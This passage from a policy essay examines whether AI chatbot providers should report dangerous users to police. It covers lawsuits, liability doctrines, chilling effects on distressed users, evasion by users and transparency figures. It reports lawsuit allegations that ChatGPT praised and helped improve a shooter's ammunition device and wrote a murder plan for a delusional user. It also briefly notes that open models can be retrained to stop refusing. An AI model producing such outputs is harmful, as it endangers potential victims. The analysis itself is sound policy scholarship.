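Violence is also hard to predict. Lior accepts that even trained psychotherapists struggle to do it, and that reviewers at AI companies usually have less expertise. To avoid liability for negligence, a provider only needs to have been reasonably careful, even if its prediction was wrong. But a jury hearing the case after a massacre would judge that care with hindsight.

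Lior also recognises the problem of scale, since a therapist sees dozens of patients and an AI provider has far more users. Limiting the duty to cases that staff have reviewed helps, because a company wouldn't be liable for every violent sentence on its servers, but it also gives the company a reason to review fewer cases. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, which they could do by keeping *Tarasoff*'s words "or should determine". Providers would then have to look for dangerous users as well as respond to those they found, so the duty would no longer be narrow.

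The lack of an identified victim may be the hardest problem. Lior calls the OpenAI case "relatively straightforward" because software flagged the account and people reviewed it. The review establishes what the company had read, but press reports about Van Rootselaar's first account don't mention a named target, so her victims' families would probably lose under the rule in *Thompson*.

A court could require providers to report serious threats to the police rather than warn the victim, because officers can look for a target that the provider can't identify. This seems a more sensible duty for an AI company than the one in *Tarasoff*, but it would be new, and a legislature is better placed than a jury to decide how serious a threat must be before a provider has to report it.

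### Lawsuits over a failure to report

AI companies had faced more than 30 lawsuits over harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT, before more Tumbler Ridge cases were filed on 2 September 2026, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Only some of these suits depend on a duty to alert the police. Many allege that the chatbot encouraged the user, and others allege that the company should have warned customers about its product.

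The Tumbler Ridge cases raise the issue of reporting most directly. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* describes an early claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old girl who was wounded. The claim alleges that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the shooter's long-range planning and took no action. Thirty more plaintiffs later joined, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

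The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If true, this would help show that a careful company would have reported her, because some of OpenAI's own staff thought it should. OpenAI could reply that people who had read the same chats disagreed, which suggests that either decision was reasonable.

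OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The choice of court could affect both the damages and the law that applies. Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978. It has also been cautious about requiring warnings. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), it let a psychiatrist reveal that an accused man planned to kidnap and kill prostitutes in Vancouver, although none had been named, but it imposed no duty on the psychiatrist to do so.

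OpenAI has also asked the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. It filed the motion weeks before the unredacted text became public on 7 December, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a readily identifiable person. That is a strong answer to a claim based on *Tarasoff*, for the reasons already given.

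OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's responses, saying the chatbot refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After a series of cautious replies in autumn 2025, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her chats selectively.

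These figures suggest the safeguards often worked. But the plaintiffs can also cite them as evidence that OpenAI's systems detected trouble hundreds of times and the company still told nobody. A refusal is automatic, so it doesn't prove an employee knew about it, and some refusals may have been unrelated to violence.

The plaintiffs may not need *Tarasoff* if ChatGPT helped the shooter. The Canadian Press reported that, according to Mother Jones, the chatbot called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. A court could find that this contributed to the danger, under the older rule for people who help someone do harm. The claim would then be about what OpenAI's product did, and the decision not to call the police would be additional evidence of carelessness.

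In the cases over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company will find it harder to plead ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had read some of the chats. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow in one of the Florida cases responded to a free-speech defence by telling the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct.

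A stalking case in California comes closer to the facts of *Tarasoff*. The plaintiff, Jane Doe, says OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but did not warn anyone named in his chats or suspend his access. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she also says the company had previously deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. If the chats named her and described violence against her, she would be an identifiable victim, but she would still have to persuade the court that a chatbot provider resembles a therapist.

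Other suits rely mainly on what the chatbot said. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a claim that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. A court could hold OpenAI liable for supplying the plan without deciding whether the company should also have called the police.

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, was the first by a state. It accuses the company of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. Lawyers call this "failure to warn" too, but here the term refers to product warnings for customers, like the label on a medicine bottle. Florida could therefore win without establishing any duty to report customers to the police.

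### Section 230 and the rulings so far

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of what others wrote. OpenAI invoked it in a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*. Edelson, the family's law firm, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that OpenAI's monitoring had repeatedly flagged his messages without any meaningful intervention.

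Section 230 is a weak defence for a chatbot's replies, because the provider's own model writes them, and a somewhat stronger one for the user's messages. Even for those messages, it may not block a claim over the provider's silence. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using the site to find women to rape and hadn't warned its members. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't block her claim, because a warning wouldn't have required the company to remove or edit anything. But the company had allegedly learned about the men from an outside source. A provider that learns of danger by monitoring chats could argue that a duty to report would amount to a duty to police its users' content.

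A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still show that the provider had a duty. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the same court held that a social website had no duty to protect a user who died after buying drugs from someone he met there, because the site's ordinary features hadn't created the danger. A plaintiff can argue that a chatbot is different because it writes its own replies and may have encouraged the attacker.

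The rulings in the AI cases have so far been about procedure. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut while similar claims went ahead in state court. Courthouse News quotes him accusing OpenAI of misstating the law on when a federal court must defer to a state court. According to Daily Journal, he also noted that liability for failure to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between suicide and harm to others. By that reasoning, a provider whose staff read about plans to shoot people should have a weaker defense than one whose software flagged only suicidal thoughts.

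A court that recognises a duty to call the police must still decide whether a call would have made a difference. In Poddar's case, the police were warned about him and released him. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have to show that officers would probably have done something that stopped Van Rootselaar, such as removing her access to guns or getting her into hospital in time. The complete chat logs may help, but the parties are still disputing how much of them to make public.

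### What a wrongly reported user could claim

Suppose a provider reports a novelist who isn't planning anything. Officers search his home, his neighbours see them, and he loses a job over it. He could bring several claims, but in the United States most would probably fail.

A defamation claim requires a false statement. If the provider sent only the novelist's own words, it said nothing false about him. Adding that he is planning a massacre would be a false statement, but most states protect people who make honest reports to the police, so that witnesses aren't afraid to call.

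California's supreme court applied this protection broadly in *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004). A customer tried to cash a cheque, and a bank employee who thought it was counterfeit called the police. Officers handcuffed and searched the customer before learning that the cheque was good. The court ruled that she couldn't sue the bank over the call, however careless it had been. California has since removed the protection for people who know their report is false or recklessly disregard the truth. It still covers ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two customers with similar names.

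A user who was wrongly reported could try to sue the provider for false arrest or malicious prosecution. But courts usually hold the police responsible for an arrest if officers made their own decision, unless the caller pushed for the arrest or knowingly lied. A claim for malicious prosecution also requires a prosecution, and the police may have left without charging him.

The terms that users accept are an obstacle to privacy claims. Mondaq reports that a federal judge in a copyright case said users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. He was deciding which ChatGPT logs OpenAI had to give its opponents and didn't rule on referrals to the authorities, but a provider would quote him to defend one.

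The novelist would have a stronger claim if the provider had broken a promise. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of misleading users about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations. A misreported user could similarly argue that he was misled if a safety notice said the company referred only imminent threats and it had referred him for something less. OpenAI would point to its broader privacy policy, so the outcome could depend on the contradiction between the two documents.

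The Stored Communications Act offers a more definite remedy, if it applies. A user can recover their losses, with a minimum of $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages if the violation was wilful. A provider that honestly believed there was an emergency has complied with the Act, even if it was mistaken. OpenAI asked Judge Corley to apply the Act to ChatGPT, which would also allow ChatGPT users to sue OpenAI for violating it.

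Europeans have somewhat better prospects of redress. Under the GDPR, they can ask a company what it has disclosed about them, though it can withhold some information to protect an investigation. They can also claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. An American may never learn why the police came, but in Canada users must be notified after an emergency disclosure.

### Who bears the loss, and what a safe harbour changes

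A safe harbour would give providers firmer protection than these doctrines. Banks have the broadest one. Under federal law, a bank that reports a possible crime to the government is not liable to anyone for the disclosure or for failing to tell the customer. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in 1997 that the bank must have acted in good faith, but the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled in 1999 that the statute contained no such condition.

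The safe harbour for child-abuse reports is narrower. It protects a provider that carries out its reporting duties, but not one that commits intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice, recklessly disregards a substantial risk of physical injury, or reports for a purpose unrelated to those duties. The exception for recklessness about physical injury would be especially useful in a law on threats, because a careless report of an armed man can lead police to shoot someone. Neither statute provides compensation for a customer whom a company reported by honest mistake.

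The table shows who pays in each situation, and how a safe harbour that covers only reports would change it.

| Provider's choice | User | Who bears the loss without a safe harbour | Effect of a safe harbour for reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Dangerous | Nobody, if police prevent the attack; otherwise the victims, who would struggle to blame a provider that alerted police | The attacker can't sue over the disclosure |
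| Report | Harmless | Mostly the user; the provider pays its legal costs and, rarely, damages | The user bears almost all of it |
| Stay silent | Dangerous | The victims, unless they prove that the provider had a duty, broke it and could have prevented the attack | No direct change, but silence becomes the riskier choice for the provider |
| Stay silent | Harmless | Nobody, apart from the privacy the user lost when staff read the chats | Fewer users end up here, because providers report more of them |

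Suppose a provider expects to pay $10 million if it stays silent about someone who goes on to attack, $50,000 if it reports someone harmless, and $200 to prepare a report. It saves money by reporting anyone with more than about a 1 in 200 chance of being an attacker. A safe harbour that removes the $50,000 leaves only the $200 cost of each report and lowers that threshold to 1 in 50,000. In the earlier illustration, about 1 in 10,000 flagged users was planning an attack, so the provider would go from reporting nobody on the strength of a flag alone to defensively reporting all one million flagged users.

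$50,000 is probably far too high for the United States, because wrongly reported users rarely win lawsuits. American providers already have much of the protection a safe harbour would give them, so legislators who add one should get something for users in return.

Lawmakers could grant immunity for reporting only if a person had read the conversation, the report stated the reviewer's doubts, and the provider told the user once the danger had passed. They could also make the provider pay a fixed sum, say $10,000, to anyone it reported whom police then cleared, without requiring the user to prove fault. With the other figures unchanged, reporting a user would save the provider money if the user had more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking. If 160 of OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in a quarter concerned harmless people, the payments would come to $1.6 million, which a large provider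 could easily afford, though a small one might need insurance.

The provider also needs some protection when it doesn't report a user. A law could shield a company whose trained staff reviewed the case promptly, applied a reasonable published test and wrote down why they didn't report it, even if the user later killed someone. Some victims would then get no compensation from the provider, but a public fund could pay them without requiring proof that the provider's staff should have foreseen the attack.

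## How users respond to being watched

Once users know that a provider might report them, some will say less, including many who are no danger to anyone. Some of those planning violence will move to another service or to a model on their own computer. The earlier estimates of how many attackers a provider could catch assumed that users would keep typing the same things.

### Reading and searching after Snowden

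In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. Penney picked 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received about 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them.

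Views immediately fell by more than 30%. Two conflicts in Gaza had greatly increased views of the article on Hamas, so Penney repeated the analysis without that article. The immediate drop was then just under 25%, and monthly views, which had been growing, began to shrink. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, so fear of surveillance might explain the remaining drop of roughly 10 percentage points.

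Penney also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with a group about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. In one model, traffic fell by 26% for the sensitive articles and 19% for the others. In a second model, which corrected for the similarity between one month's traffic and the next, the falls were 25% and 7%. Both results suggest that some readers stayed away, but the estimates of how many differ a good deal.

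The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker, because the downward trend appears only when the Hamas article is left out. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the method but noted that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. But that move should also have affected the comparison articles, and their trend didn't change significantly.

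Penney's findings became evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA. In *Second Salzberg Declaration*, the government's expert, Salzberg (2019), called the comparison articles "inappropriate controls" and said the data couldn't show whether an effect continued after 2014 or came from the programme in dispute. In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) had already called Salzberg's analysis flawed. Although it matters in the lawsuit which programme frightened readers, it hardly matters for chatbots, where the question is how people react to news of monitoring in general.

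*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries. According to Penney, it found a 5% fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a headline announcing that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Priceonomics reported that Americans didn't cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "gender reassignment", though users abroad did. Google Trends gives relative popularity rather than raw counts, which makes a small change harder to interpret.

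Other research found less of an effect. Penney cites Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and use of the anonymity tool Tor, which found that people changed their behaviour straight after the revelations but that the changes "faded quickly".

These results apply only partly to a company's scanning. A provider scans largely to enforce its own rules and rarely contacts the police, so it may frighten people less than a spy agency does. But Wikipedia's readers were only looking things up, and Penney found no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for it. Chatbot users write down their own thoughts, often under accounts that identify them, and news outlets now report police arriving at users' homes. The effect could well be smaller than Penney's 10 points for ordinary questions and larger for admissions of violent or suicidal thoughts.

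### What people tell chatbots

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% discussed their health with ChatGPT and over a third discussed their finances. Each person also rated 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their conversations. Neither the recipient (a hospital, a technology company or a government agency) nor the purpose (advertising or fighting terrorism) made a detectable difference, but people objected less if they had consented or if the data was anonymous.

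This is some reason to think that findings about state surveillance apply to companies too. It also suggests that users would object to referrals, which must identify the user and can't wait for his consent. However, none of the scenarios involved a user threatening to kill someone, and respondents might have made an exception for that. In *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, an interview study of patients, almost all participants expected a human to step in if a user mentioned harming himself or others. They were discussing a mental-health app, and may have had in mind a counsellor rather than a police officer.

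Most users don't seem to be limiting what they tell chatbots yet. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, only 25% knew that police or courts could subpoena AI chats. Among those who used AI, 32% had told it something they had kept from people such as friends, parents or doctors. DuckDuckGo sells a more private way to use chatbots, so it benefits from such findings.

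If users are open because they don't know about monitoring, they may become more guarded as they learn about it. Nine of the women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) were already worried about government access to conversations on subjects such as abortion. Their concerns included chats being flagged as criminal because of certain words or the user's location.

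Polls are a poor guide to how many people will change what they do. Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* found that 65.8% said privacy concerns wouldn't make them use AI less. *90% of people don't trust AI with their data*, a survey by the security company Malwarebytes, found that 43% said they had stopped using ChatGPT over privacy. People also report more fear than their behaviour shows. The Wikimedia Foundation summarised a 2017 survey by Penney in which 78% of American internet users said government surveillance chilled their online speech, far more than the drop in Wikipedia reading would suggest.

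The survey in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) also found that people became more cautious when someone else in their social network received a legal threat. A police visit to one harmless user could therefore make his friends more cautious too.

### Hiding suicidal thoughts

Research on what patients hide from clinicians is closer to the case of what a distressed person might tell a chatbot. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* surveyed two American samples of 2,011 and 2,499 people, and found that about 37% of those who had been suicidal had hidden it from a clinician. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,770 people in 12 countries who had had suicidal thoughts. The share who had concealed them ranged from 7.2%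 in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States.

Some people hide suicidal thoughts from their therapist because they fear forced intervention. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) asked 66 therapy clients why they had done so. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the therapist reduced or controlled that threat. The sample was small, and Blanchard, whose doctoral thesis reports the research, notes that it under-represented men and minorities.

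Larger studies suggest that fear of intervention is only part of the explanation. In the two American samples, over 70% of people who had hidden suicidal thoughts, depression, abuse or sexual assault said they were embarrassed. Life in Mind's *Non disclosing youth* describes a survey of 513 young Australians who had been suicidal and had seen a mental-health professional. Of these, 39% had never told the professional they had been suicidal. The published study, *Non-disclosing youth*, reports that about a quarter of the respondents doubted that the professional would keep it confidential.

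Confiding in a chatbot can be less embarrassing than confiding in a person. *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents who self-injure, quotes one participant as saying, "It's almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human." Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the telephone less than 24 hours later. Some people may therefore tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else, and they could lose that outlet if they learned that an employee might read their messages.

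OpenAI's policy is not to send self-harm cases to the police, but that won't reassure users who haven't heard of it. A student interviewed for *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was reluctant to be honest with her counsellor because she was studying out of state and didn't know the reporting laws. Clinicians in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, a study of care for military-affiliated clients, deal with this by explaining beforehand what would and wouldn't lead to hospitalization.

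When a user first mentions suicide, a chatbot could similarly explain that the provider doesn't report self-harm to the police but may report a threat to someone else. That explanation has to be true, and five of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues examined haven't ruled out reporting self-harm to the police. It would also do little to reassure a harmless person who wants help controlling violent thoughts, because he has reason to fear being reported.

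### How dangerous users can avoid detection

A banned user can open a new account, as Van Rootselaar did. Providers can check new accounts for the banned user's phone number, payment card or device, but a user who expects this can change all three.

Users can also switch providers. Van Rootselaar wrote that she would use another AI model. Others may go through an intermediary such as DuckDuckGo, which advertises free, anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If the intermediary doesn't pass on its users' identities, the company running the model might detect a threat but be unable to tell police who typed it.

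An open-weight model is harder still to monitor. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download them and run the model offline. Those conversations never reach a provider, so a legal duty on providers to scan or report has no effect on them. Users can also retrain these models to stop refusing requests. The most capable models need expensive hardware, but a person planning a shooting doesn't need one of those, and smaller models run on a good laptop.

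Police can't treat downloading an open model as a warning sign, because many people have good reasons to do it. Tran and colleagues note that organisations in medicine and journalism have adopted open models to protect patients' and clients' data.

Monitoring can also make a dangerous user worse off if it drives him away from mainstream chatbots. These may refuse to help with an attack and suggest a crisis line, but a model he has retrained himself may do neither.

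Many attackers are careless about being watched. The woman in Florida typed her threats into an account that Anthropic could read, and Livelsberger even asked ChatGPT how to get an anonymous phone. Preibusch found that new privacy habits soon faded, which also suggests that most people go back to whatever is convenient.

But the known cases overstate how common carelessness is, because a planner who used an offline model may have left no record. Publicity will also teach some users to be careful. Tech Times' *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) said in its headline that the Florida woman had "ended up in handcuffs".

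Reporting still has some value if some dangerous users leave. If a fifth of the 50 or so planners referred in the earlier illustration moved out of the provider's reach, it would still refer about 40. The ten it lost would probably be the more careful ones, who may also be better at carrying out an attack. Losing them matters most for biological and cyber weapons, where users with the skills to do serious harm are also likely to know how to run a model themselves.

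Malicious users could try to get other people reported. Al-Sibai asked in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* how OpenAI would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats so that police would raid the enemy's home. Before naming a suspect, a provider should check whether the login history and payment details fit the person whose name is on the account, and tell police if they don't.

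### When monitoring could cost more lives than it saves

A simple formula shows what would have to be true for monitoring to save lives overall:

net lives saved = (R × p × d) − (D × c × h)

R is the number of planners the provider refers in a year, p is the chance that a referral prevents an attack that would otherwise have happened, and d is the average number of deaths in such an attack. D is the number of distressed users who would turn to the chatbot for help, c is the share of them who stop because of monitoring, and h is the added risk of death for each person who stops.

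Suppose the provider refers 40 planners, one referral in four prevents an attack, and each attack would have killed four people. Monitoring then saves 40 lives. Suppose also that 10 million of the provider's 1 billion users would seek help for suicidal thoughts or similar distress. The table shows how many of them would die because they stopped seeking help.

| Share who stop seeking help | People who stop | Deaths if the added risk is 1 in 100,000 | Deaths if it is 1 in 10,000 | Deaths if it is 1 in 1,000 |
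|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

If stopping seeking help raises a distressed user's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, monitoring saves lives overall as long as fewer than 4% of distressed users stop. If it raises the risk by 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.4%. Small changes in the share who stop matter this much because there are 250,000 times as many distressed users as referred planners.

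The same arithmetic applies when a provider loosens its threshold. In an earlier example, a looser test referred 12 more planners and 800 more harmless users. With the figures above, referring those 12 planners would save 12 lives. If the added risk were 1 in 10,000, that gain would disappear once news of the extra police visits led another 1.2% of distressed users to stop seeking help.

Of the six quantities, only the number of deaths per attack is reasonably well known. Providers could estimate how many distressed users they have. If police told them what each referral led to, they could also learn how many of the users they refer were really planning attacks. Nobody has a good estimate of how often a referral prevents an attack. Cheon and colleagues leave the question of whether knowing about referrals makes people less likely to seek help to future research.

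The added risk of death is the hardest to estimate. It might be negative, because some people who stopped confiding in a chatbot would talk to a friend or doctor instead, and lawsuits allege that ChatGPT has made some users' suicidal thoughts worse. But others would tell nobody. The formula also leaves out people who might have become violent but would have accepted a chatbot's suggestion to get treatment. If monitoring stops them from confiding in a chatbot, it could cause some attacks as well as prevent others.

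Providers could measure part of this with Penney's method. They could count how many users mentioned suicidal or violent thoughts each week before and after widely reported events, such as the Florida arrest, and compare the change with the change for topics that nobody would fear discussing. They would have to use the same detection software throughout and include people who had left the service. Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment in which they explained the referral policy to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and compared what the two halves told the chatbot. Neither method would show what happened to the people who stayed silent, because that would require following them for years, with their consent, through health and death records.

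## Holding providers and police to account

Neither a user whom a provider wrongly reports nor the family of a victim whose attacker it didn't report can see the evidence, because it is in files that only the provider and the police can open. The figures that providers publish about their dealings with governments mostly cover the demands they receive, not the users they report.

### What providers publish

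On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

OpenAI's figures on government requests are more detailed. Content requests are demands for conversations, usually by warrant, and non-content requests are for details such as names and payment records. The table combines the figures OpenAI gives for 2026 with those from its reports for late 2024 and late 2025.

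| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

OpenAI reports that it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received in late 2025, but only one of the ten emergency requests.

Governments demanded conversations from OpenAI 146 times in six months, while OpenAI reported users to the authorities on its own initiative more than 200 times in three months. The counts cover different periods, and a voluntary report may contain only part of a chat. But OpenAI publishes less about its voluntary reports than about government demands, although the reports are probably more frequent and no judge reviews them beforehand.

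Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, but it gives no number for referrals over violence. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two demands for content, 20 for other account data and no emergency requests. The San Francisco Focal found the closest thing to a count of its referrals in San Francisco police records, which show five reports in 2026 about threats that users made in Claude chats. Those records cover one city and threats against the company, so they leave out cases like the Florida arrest.

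The older technology companies count requests across all their products. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists 27,412 requests for consumer data in the second half of 2025, without separating its Copilot chatbot from Outlook or Xbox. Microsoft states as a principle that it discloses customer data "only when legally compelled to do so". On the same page it explains, without saying how often, that it sometimes reports users on its own initiative, for instance in an emergency or when it is the victim of a crime.

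Google's *Transparency Report* gives six-monthly counts of government requests and the accounts they concern. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* reports 374,516 requests for the first half of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) postpones the figures for the second half to a later report because Meta was changing its publication schedule. A referral wouldn't appear in either count, because no government asked for it. Cheon and colleagues couldn't find even a law-enforcement policy for xAI.

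OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Each report is to include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing any particular figure, such as the number of referrals by country.

### Why a count isn't enough

OpenAI said its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories to support this. Rijo describes both. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was a Kyrgyz news site's retelling of a BBC story about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. The authorities accused him of discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody before his release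 on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man was detained for almost two months. The total number of referrals would rise by one in either case. This referral is probably not among the 200, because counting back 54 days from his release puts the start of his detention around 20 June, in the second quarter.

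Two invented providers show what a total can hide.

| In one quarter | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Users whom staff reviewed but didn't refer | 4,000 | 300 |
| Referrals made within a day of the flag | 180 | 40 |
| Police found a real danger | 50 | 6 |
| Police found no danger | 110 | 170 |
| Police sent no answer | 40 | 24 |
| Known attackers whom staff had reviewed and let go | 0 | 2 |

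Provider B's staff refer two of every five users they review. Their referrals are usually late and wrong, and they still fail to refer two attackers. Provider A refers about one in 21 and does much better. Someone who saw only the top line would think the two providers were equally good.

Adding precision alone wouldn't be enough, because a provider could raise it by referring only users who announce a target and a date. Counting the attackers it missed would show the downside of referring so few users.

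### Who holds the missing figures

| Figure | What it would show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged, and users whose chats staff read | How many people lose privacy for each referral | The provider |
| Reviewed cases that staff didn't refer | How selective the reviewers are | The provider |
| Referrals by ground and by country | Whether the channel has spread beyond threats to life, or reaches governments that misuse it | The provider |
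| Median and longest time from flag to referral | Whether staff treat urgent threats as urgent | The provider |
| Police response: none, a call, a visit, a search or an arrest | What a referral does to the person reported | The police |
| Charges, and whether they depend on the chat alone | Whether referrals mainly lead to punishment for words | Prosecutors and courts |
| People whom police found to be no danger | False positives | The police |
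| Known attackers who had an account, and how far each case got | Missed attackers | Police know who the attackers are, and the provider knows who had an account |

A provider could publish the first four now. European law already requires similar reporting on requests that authorities send to providers. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports disclosure requests from EU governments by country and type of content, along with its median response time in hours.

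Small numbers can identify people, so a provider might have to group countries that received only one or two referrals. But it shouldn't use very wide ranges. American law makes OpenAI report national security requests in bands, and its figure for late 2025 was "0-249". A band that wide could hide a whole quarter's referrals.

Figures on how police respond to referrals are the hardest to get. Officers rarely return outcome forms even to NCMEC, and a chatbot referral may pass through several agencies. In the Brazilian case, local police would have had to send the result back through a ministry and the FBI to OpenAI. Police also have reasons to withhold these figures, since a list of fruitless visits is embarrassing and a record of a referral they ignored before a killing is much worse.

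Some results are also hard to classify. If officers visit a man and nothing happens afterwards, they may have calmed him down, or he may never have been dangerous. Officers should therefore use a short form to report what they did and found, not whether they prevented an attack. A statute could give police 90 days to report that they found a danger, found none, couldn't find the person or didn't look. The statute couldn't bind foreign police, but a provider could at least publish the names of agencies that never reply.

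At present, such facts come out through the press. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the man who threatened Anthropic's chief executive hadn't been arrested or charged by 4 September. The public knows this because a newspaper obtained the police report and contacted him.

### Telling the user, and the case for secrecy

Providers already have a procedure for telling users about government requests. Google emails the user before it discloses data. In an emergency it may skip the email, but it promises to notify the user later "if we learn that the emergency has passed". No company in Cheon and colleagues' study makes such a promise to users it reports to the authorities on its own initiative. The study recommends a notice rule under which a company could delay or omit the notice if it would obstruct an investigation or increase the danger, but would have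 to record why.

There are good reasons to delay telling users that police have their messages. A man who finds out can hide a weapon, warn an accomplice or delete what is on his phone. If he threatened his wife, the notice could put her in more danger. People planning attacks could also compare notices to work out what gets a user reported.

These reasons don't justify never telling users they were reported. A notice can give the date, the agency and the messages the provider sent without explaining how its software found them. Providers also usually ban the users they report, which tips them off straight away, so a notice six months later usually wouldn't be their first warning.

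People whom police never visited need a notice most, because they may have a police record for a short story and no other way of finding out. American patients already have a right that could serve as a model. Cheon and colleagues note that HIPAA lets patients ask for a list of disclosures of their health information, including those made to avert a serious threat.

Even a safe notice will make some harmless users and their friends confide less in chatbots, but these people will be reacting to something that really happened.

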